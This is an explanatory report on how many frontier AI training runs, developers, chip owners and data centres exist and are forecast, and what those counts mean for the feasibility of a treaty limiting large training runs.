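# Counting frontier AI training runs and compute holders to judge whether a treaty is feasible

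## What is counted, and why the number matters for a treaty

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a very large set of numbers, which are adjusted during training as the model learns from data. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips and costs tens of millions of dollars or more in computation alone. Since 2023 researchers have drafted several international treaties that would forbid the largest training runs or allow them only under inspection, but none is in force. The feasibility of such a treaty depends in part on how many firms and governments it would have to bind. Analysts have tried to estimate this by counting large models, the organisations that build them and the chips used to train them.

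### Training compute and thresholds

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Its example is the A100, an older AI chip from the American company Nvidia with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten such chips would do ten times as much in a week, or the same amount in a tenth of the time.

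A *training run* is one continuous effort to train a base model. Developers then adapt the base model in further rounds of training, so anyone counting models has to decide whether each adapted version is a new entry. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose public databases underlie much of this work, counts only distinct runs. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single entry because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Heim and Koessler also leave out the later rounds. They estimated in 2024 that these rounds usually add around 1% more compute, though they accept that the rounds can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At least one treaty draft since then sets a separate limit for the later rounds.

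A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule or a count applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes duties at 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, only four of which specify a threshold. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest proposal to 10^27 in the two most permissive, a thousandfold difference. The number of actors a treaty must reach therefore depends heavily on the proposal.

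A threshold can also move with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts both the number of models above fixed compute thresholds and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. The first number climbs steeply while the second stays roughly level, so part of any rise in the count above a fixed threshold comes from keeping that threshold fixed while spending grows. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also uses a relative measure, defining a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. A measure based on rank cannot show whether more developers are reaching a given scale.

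According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), compute is easier to count than the other ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody has a good measure of talent. A chip is a physical object with finite capacity, and two users cannot occupy the same capacity at once. Advanced chips are also scarce, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Developers can calculate a run's compute before it starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and the firm that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the design or the data.

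Compute also tracks what a model can do, though loosely. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training runs get larger, and lower error tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler find that the links from compute to error, from error to capability and from capability to risk are all loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They recommend using thresholds as a first filter to select models for closer examination. A treaty that bans every run above a line relies on compute more heavily than a filter does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the strictest proposal, accepts this and deliberately sets its line low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

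### From FLOP to chips and days

Chips come in many types, so analysts add them up in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in early 2026, put the worldwide total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

What follows is arithmetic, and its result is only as good as its assumptions. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, as 1,979 trillion operations a second. That figure relies on "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the calculations; a footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) halves it for work without sparsity, which leaves about 990 trillion. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed on average. Assume also that the run lasts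 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then one chip performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing a threshold by this number gives how many chips are needed to reach it in 100 days. The other columns differ only in the length of the run.

| Training compute | H100s for a 30-day run | H100s for a 100-day run | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 970,000 | 290,000 | 80,000 |
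| 10^26 FLOP | 97,000 | 29,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,700 | 2,900 | 800 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 970 | 290 | 80 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Other reasonable assumptions change these figures by a factor of two or three. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and 50% utilisation. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 11,700 H100s instead of 29,000. At the rental price Heim and Koessler use, $1.80 per chip-hour, the 29,000 chips would cost about $126 million. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million for a run of that size, which implies that each chip does nearly twice as much computation. Newer, faster chips would reduce the physical count further, though a count in H100-equivalents already allows for most of that.

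The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents to go unmonitored. Under the table's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster limit is low enough to support the ban. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so inspectors who watched only the large sites would miss runs on unmonitored clusters that require approval.

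### Five different counts

The statement "the number of frontier AI actors is growing" can refer to any of five quantities. The most familiar is the number of models above a training compute threshold. According to Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. A second quantity is the number of developers that have trained such a model, which is smaller because one developer often trains several.

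Capable actors are the firms and states that could carry out a run of a given size, whether or not they have done so. No register lists them. Kumar and Manning propose bounding their number using the share of training compute that the largest run consumes. If one run takes half of the compute used to train a year's released models, at most two developers can have trained at that scale; if it takes 5%, at most twenty can have. The bound reflects how developers actually divided their compute, so it may well understate how many could train at that scale, since a firm can move chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

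Chip owners are another distinct group. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which trains its own models, rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

The last things to count are sites, the data centres that house the chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the same project launched with 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15%. Builders opened new sites in between, but Epoch AI also widened its search, so the two totals are a poor measure of how fast the number of sites is growing. A site's location also doesn't establish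 who uses it, because customers can reach many of these machines remotely through cloud services, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

One of these counts can rise while the others stay the same. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ten simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP each would occupy about 29,000 of them, less than 2% of the total, for 100 days. If OpenAI carried out those runs, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would rise by ten. The number of developers with such a model would not change, because OpenAI is already one of them, and neither would the number of capable actors. OpenAI would need no new chips or buildings, so the numbers of owners and sites would also stay the same.

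Suppose instead that a government with no AI industry bought 29,000 H100s, installed them in a new data centre and hired people able to use them, but trained no models. The numbers of owners, sites and capable actors would each rise by one, while the number of models would not change.

### From counts to treaties

A treaty on training works only if it covers every actor able to do the forbidden training. As the number of such actors grows, there are more parties to persuade and more places to check, so the treaty becomes harder to agree on and enforce. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief makes the optimistic part of this argument, that because so few companies have the means to build frontier AI, a system of verification (checking whether other parties are complying) would require "buy-in from a smaller number of players".

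Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt, demand full coverage most firmly. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries", because whoever stays outside will catch up. They guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. Both figures are judgements about the size of a lead, which can change.

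Barnett (2026), writing from the same institute, is less absolute in *The Closing Window*. He thinks governments might manage a few non-complying states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. In his account, the treaty would fail if the absolute number of untracked chips were large enough, even if the great majority remained easy to track. The arithmetic supports this. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or about one in 500 of the world's 15 million. A regime that tracked 99% of the world's chips would leave 150,000 outside, enough for five such runs at once. The coverage requirement is therefore better stated in terms of chips: no actor outside the treaty may hold enough of them for a forbidden run.

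A small number of developers does not necessarily mean a small number of treaty parties, because developers are mostly firms and the parties are states. Ten new American developers add no government to the negotiation, whereas a single capable developer in a new country may add one. The number of states can also overstate how many must bargain. Scher and colleagues propose starting with an executive council of two, the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to amend when fewer parties must consent. Other countries would join around it. This keeps the bargaining group small as membership grows, provided that the two can persuade the others to join. Scher and colleagues expect that they could, but offer no test of this.

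The number of places inspectors must check depends on where the chips are, whoever the developers are. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres. The threshold also matters, because smaller training runs are far easier to hide. Based on the power figures Sastry and colleagues give for an eight-chip H100 system, each chip draws roughly as much electricity as an average American home. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would then draw as much power as 29,000 homes, and a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP as much as 290. This argument applies only to training. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would also have to watch every small cluster in the world.

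Some of these premises can be tested against evidence. Data on who trains models and who owns chips, combined with estimates of how quickly training gets cheaper, can show whether the number of capable actors is growing or the same few firms are training more models. Research on monitoring and on bargaining among many parties can help show whether a larger group makes checking and agreement harder, and by how much. The demand for full coverage is harder to test by counting, because it depends on how close the most capable outsider is to the frontier and how much compute a dangerous model requires.

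## How databases estimate the size of training runs

Counting training runs above a threshold requires a compute figure for each model, and most developers do not publish one. Epoch AI's database of AI models is the main attempt to supply the missing figures. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, it held 3,731 models in late November 2026 and gave a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. Developers reported some of these figures, and Epoch AI estimated the rest by methods that range from simple multiplication to educated guesswork.

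### Finding the models

Epoch AI first has to learn that a model exists. For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it reviewed all recent releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other developers already in the database. To find companies it had missed, it searched leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests (benchmarks). It picked out any model that did at least as well as the weakest of three early models above the threshold. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

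An earlier search by Rahman, Owen and You (2024), described in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, covered smaller models and more languages. They looked for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, an amount of compute that then cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They entered AI keywords into search engines in 15 languages besides English and read the top 100 results for each. Searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, found many large models they had not known about. Epoch AI now runs an automated search every week and aims to add major models within two weeks of release. Less prominent models can take months, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, so the database always lists fewer recent models than it eventually will.

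The database includes a model only if there is reliable documentation that it exists, it has a component that learns, and somebody actually trained it. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, has over a million monthly users or was expensive to train. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Some published analyses include only notable models, which greatly reduces the count at lower compute thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Coverage is even worse below 10^23 FLOP, where the search for large models stops, but the approval rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts at 10^22 FLOP.

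The definitions also vary within Epoch AI's own documentation. One version sets the citation threshold for a notable model at 1,000, and another sets it at 5,000. One passage defines a "frontier" model as one of the ten largest at its release, and another as one of the five largest. Totals published at different times may therefore use different definitions.

Epoch AI counts only base models, because anyone can adapt a downloadable model and nobody could track all the variants. It accepts that some variants could be significant in their own right. The rule is hard to apply when a developer does not disclose which model it started from. For example, the list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The last two are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on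 a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the list counts one base model three times.

Leaving out the later rounds of training also matters more than it did in 2024, when Heim and Koessler estimated that they added about 1% to compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that by late 2025 the compute used in these rounds was becoming comparable to that used to train the base model. A developer could then use more than 10^25 FLOP to adapt a single base model without adding an entry to the list.

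### Counting operations and counting chips

Where a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI calculates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes six in all. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

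6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some models use only part of their network for each token. For these models, the formula uses the number of parameters active per token, which can be far below the total.

If the size or the data is unknown, the hardware may be enough. The formula is the one behind the earlier table of chip counts:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

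Epoch AI estimates that large training runs achieve around 30–50% of their chips' peak speed, a share known as utilisation. Because this range is fairly narrow, compute can be estimated with only a modest error when a developer reports its chips and training time but not its utilisation.

Both methods can be applied to Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. Meta reported using 1.72 million A100 chip-hours. At 312 trillion operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results differ by about 9%.

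GPT-4 is harder to estimate because OpenAI has published neither set of numbers. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. With utilisation between 30% and 50%, the formula gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25. The whole range is above 10^25, so GPT-4's place on the list depends much more on the leak's accuracy than on the assumed utilisation.

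Epoch AI labels each database entry by its uncertainty. It expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for a "Confident" entry, 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", each with 90% probability. The label reflects the least certain of the entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry because its chip count and training duration are second-hand. Its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels and rates GPT-4 "low-precision", a step above speculative, so a reader who saw only the list could easily think the figure is more certain than it is.

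### Inferring compute from test scores

When there is no usable information about a model's size, data or hardware, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. The estimates differ between benchmarks, and Epoch AI takes the median.

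Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating that compute as if the developers had disclosed nothing. In one test, it held out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Held-out model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
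| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That error is tolerable when drawing a long-term trend across several orders of magnitude, but it is a larger problem when deciding whether a model exceeds a threshold. Five of the seven results are for models that were actually below 10^25 FLOP, and the method put two of those five above it. Seven results are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that this mistake is easy to make.

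The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of new models. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given score, but the curve is fitted to older, less efficient models. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was too recent for the curve. It also does not use the method on reasoning models, because they use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores without a larger training run.

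Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and OpenAI and Google both had ample hardware, so Epoch AI concluded that the two models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP.

### The list above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI used these methods to identify 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The entries end in mid-2025. Epoch AI calls nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Epoch AI included OpenAI's o3, for instance, because of the likely quality of its base model and the hardware available to OpenAI. Such entries make it hard to tell whether a developer carried out a run of this size or only had the capacity to do so.

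Of the 25 listed models with a compute figure, 12 are within a factor of 2.2 of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and eight of those 12 figures are low-precision. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. If a quarter of each group were on the wrong side, three models would leave the list and five or six would join it, raising the total from 33 to about 36.

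The total moves little because the errors partly cancel, but eight or nine models would have been on the other side of the threshold. This matters for a treaty because a single model can put a country on the list. Saudi Arabia's only entry is Aramco's Metabrain, which has a low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the errors all ran in the same direction, they would not cancel, and the total could move much further. The best guess is 33 models, but the range is wide. Counting only the high-precision entries gives nine, and adding all 22 doubtful models to the 33 gives 55, though neither extreme is likely.

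For late 2026, Epoch AI's documentation gives a total only at a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. In November 2026, Epoch AI flagged 521 models as possibly above that threshold. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 167 such models, 81 confirmed and 86 unconfirmed. Some of the increase may come from better searching, and the criteria for doubtful cases may also have changed.

The documentation gives no current total for models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Users can count them from the downloadable data, but the count for 10^25 would be a range. DataHub's *API Access*, which describes a March 2026 copy of the data, lists one column for models estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP and another for models that may exceed it. The number above 10^25 is almost certainly higher now than the 33 of mid-2025, because a cumulative count above a fixed threshold can fall only when someone corrects an old entry,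 but the published totals do not show how much higher.

### The few entries above 10^26 FLOP

Only two models on the mid-2025 list have estimates above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. xAI's Grok-3 has a high-precision estimate of 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI reasoned that Anthropic had probably scaled up Claude Opus 4 from earlier models whose approximate cost was known, and put the likely range at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, the lower end of which is half the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 and would cross the threshold if the true figure were 1.6 times the estimate.

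As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That brings the number of models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP to three. Two are xAI's, and the third is Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative. The number of known developers at that scale is therefore two if that estimate is counted and one if it isn't. Some models without an estimate may also exceed 10^26 FLOP.

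The size of xAI's training runs is disputed, even though Epoch AI considers its entries for the company high-precision. Transformer reports a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls it dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26.

### Runs that leave no public trace

The search methods all depend on something public, such as an announcement, a test score or a download, so they can miss any large models that developers keep secret. Rahman and colleagues say they do not know how many developers have done this. It can also be unclear whose model a product uses. When Rahman and colleagues were writing, the software company Salesforce sold a chatbot called EinsteinGPT that could have run on an OpenAI model or on a large model of Salesforce's own.

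Companies have the computing capacity for unannounced runs. Epoch AI compared the compute that three developers used for research and development with the compute used for their models' final training runs. Final runs were a minority of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and also at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending as they prepared to go public. Much of the rest probably went to experiments far smaller than a frontier run, so this is weak evidence for hidden large models. Still, a list of released models covers only part of what these companies do with their chips.

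Secret government runs are harder still to count. Two of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed came from government institutions, so states do publish some of their work. But the database's first condition for entry is reliable public documentation, which a classified military model would lack, so its absence from the database is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Tracking hardware is a better check, because a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s by the earlier calculation, and few governments could obtain that many unnoticed.

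### Completeness in 2026

Epoch AI is still finding new models, and its database grew from 3,545 entries in mid-June 2026 to 3,731 in late November. But estimates of how much compute the largest models used seem to be getting less certain. Of the 33 models on the 10^25 list, only three of the 21 released before 2025 have speculative estimates, compared with seven of the 12 announced in the first half of 2025. All ten speculative estimates are for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none of those companies' 19 entries is high-precision. The most precise estimates are for models from developers such as Meta and Nvidia, which publish details of their models.

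The list cannot show whether this continued into 2026, and neither can the share of database entries with a compute figure (38%), because that share covers models going back to 1950. An indirect sign is that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was still the largest known run 14 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

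Developers may actually have stopped increasing the size of their largest runs. Transformer reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used less compute for its base model than GPT-4.5 did. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

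A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation in 2026 than it was in 2025. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest site that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions for a 100-day run, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4. Their owners may have used them for other work, so the capacity does not prove that a larger run took place. But the three companies whose runs are hardest to estimate are among the most likely to have carried one out, and the database might list the resulting model without a compute figure.

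## Forecasts of how many models will pass each threshold

Two forecasts, published by Kumar and Manning in April 2025 and by Epoch AI in May 2025, estimate how many models will exceed each compute threshold in the coming years. Both extrapolate from the notable models in Epoch AI's database, so they share its gaps. Kumar and Manning start from the computing power of the whole AI industry and divide it up, while Epoch AI starts from the largest single training run and estimates how many smaller ones accompany it. Neither predicts the number of developers, which matters more for a treaty than the number of models, though Epoch AI lists this as a task for later work.

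### Dividing up the industry's compute

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute that the industry will use for AI of every kind. They combine two growth rates to do this. The compute used to train notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has compute for all AI work growing 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They admit that the weighting is subjective.

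Next they assume that training models for release takes 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to serving users. Public estimates of this share vary widely. The figure from GATE, an economic model built by Epoch AI, is 90% for 2024, perhaps because that figure includes experiments.

The third step divides the training compute among models of different sizes, where "size" means a model's training compute. Kumar and Manning found that one pattern fitted every year from 2017 to 2023:

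share of compute spent on models of size m or smaller = (m ÷ size of largest model)^k

The exponent k was always between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is exactly 1, models up to a tenth of the largest model's size use a tenth of the compute. Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore use 90%, the next tenfold band uses 9%, and the band below that uses 0.9%. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. About 90% of that year's 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP went to models above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute.

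Finally, their program draws models at random from each band until the models use up the band's compute, then counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. They report the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

### How concentration drives the forecast

Kumar and Manning set the size of the largest run using the *largest model share*, the fraction of a year's training compute that the largest run consumes. The earlier limits of at most two developers at 50% and twenty at 5% come from this share. The share fell from 46% in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, to 15% in 2022 and about 10% in 2024.

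For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning draw the share from between 5% and 50%, with a midpoint of about 16%. They favour low values because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. Because the forecast assumes that frontier training will spread to more developers, its results are not evidence that this will happen.

A simplified version of their calculation shows how much depends on this choice. If k is 1, each tenfold band receives ten times as much compute as the band below, and its models are also ten times as large, so every band contains the same number of models. That number is about 2.3 divided by the largest model share, assuming the models are spread evenly within a band on a logarithmic scale. The number of new models above a threshold in a given year is then

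new models ≈ (2.3 ÷ largest model share) × log10(largest run ÷ threshold).

Training GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10% of all training compute in 2024, so the total that year was about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At Kumar and Manning's median growth rate, the total reaches 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. By 2028, allowing for the smaller share of compute that goes to training, it reaches 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

| Largest model share | Largest run in 2026 (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 in 2026 | Largest run in 2028 (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 in 2028 |
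|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 × 10^27 | 7 | 4.0 × 10^28 | 12 |
| 16% | 1.0 × 10^27 | 15 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 31 |
| 5% | 3.2 × 10^26 | 23 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 74 |

The middle row comes close to Kumar and Manning's full model, in which the median total rises by 17 in 2026 and by 34 in 2028. The least concentrated case has three times as many models as the most concentrated case in 2026, and six times as many in 2028. Total compute matters much less, since doubling it would add only about four models a year at a share of 16%.

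At higher thresholds the effect can reverse. The formula gives two runs above 10^27 FLOP in 2026 with a share of 50%, but none with a share of 5%, because even the largest run is then too small. Spreading the same compute among more developers produces more moderate-sized runs and fewer very large ones. For the next few years, this makes it a bigger problem for a treaty with a low limit than for one with a high limit.

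### Six inputs and three scenarios

Epoch AI's first three inputs determine the size of the largest run: its hardware cost, computing speed per dollar, and length. The hardware cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, and in Epoch AI's median scenario that cost roughly triples every year. Speed per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Runs start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year. Together these trends continue the historical growth in training compute, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6-fold a year.

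The number of smaller runs depends on the other three inputs: the total number of notable models released each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of model sizes below the largest. Epoch AI then draws the year's models from that spread and counts those above each threshold.

Three of the six inputs differ between scenarios. These are their values for 2030:

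| Input | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Developers finish the clusters already under construction, spending levels off, and only one or two developers sustain it. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers train near the frontier.

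Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for the forecast training runs. The median scenario needs around 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, about half of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, even after Epoch AI halved its investment figure to make it more realistic. Epoch AI calls that plausible but unlikely, so the top of its range deserves less weight than the middle.

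In Epoch AI's model, the number of runs near the frontier has a large effect on the count of models above 10^26 FLOP at first and hardly any by 2030, while in Kumar and Manning's model the effect of concentration grows. Epoch AI fixes the total number of models separately, so once 10^26 FLOP is an ordinary size, moving a few models closer to the frontier does not change how many exceed it. Kumar and Manning's model does not fix the total, so it adds smaller runs until they have used all the compute.

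### What the forecasts predict

The totals in the table are cumulative. Epoch AI states its totals for the start of each year, and the table lists them at the end of the previous year.

| Date | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Above 10^26, Epoch AI median (conservative to aggressive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
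| End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The two medians for 10^26 FLOP are close for 2026 but far apart for 2027. The ranges are not comparable because Kumar and Manning's intervals come from random variation in their inputs, whereas Epoch AI chose its outer scenarios as plausible extremes. Epoch AI gives no probability that the actual number will fall between them.

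A third forecast is much less certain. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026. Across those dates, the lowest bound of its confidence intervals is 25 models and the highest is 2,007.

### Backtests and selection bias

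Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and the true count fell within their 90% interval every time. In 2023, for example, 19 notable models exceeded 10^24 FLOP, against an interval of 13 to 44. But they had also used these years to set the model's inputs, so the test shows that the method can reproduce the past but is weak evidence that it can predict. No model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP by then, so the test did not cover the threshold where the two forecasts can best be compared.

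Epoch AI ran a stricter test, using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were wrong by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. Errors of that size are small for a forecast of 235 models but large for a forecast of ten. The test used a simpler version of the method, which extrapolated training compute directly and left out investment and hardware prices.

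Neither test addresses the bias from counting only notable models. Of the 324 models mentioned earlier that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, only 84 were both notable and had a specific compute estimate. The true number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could therefore be four times the forecast or more. The bias is small at the frontier, where almost every model is expensive enough to count as notable, but it could affect higher thresholds as the largest runs grow. If the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP in 2028, a 10^25 model will be as far below it as a 10^23 model was below the largest runs of 2025.

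Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, their median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 359, and their median for 10^26 rises from 81 to 113. They have no data on how large the correction should be, but it suggests that a treaty with a low limit would cover considerably more runs than the headline forecasts indicate.

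### The forecasts against the known count

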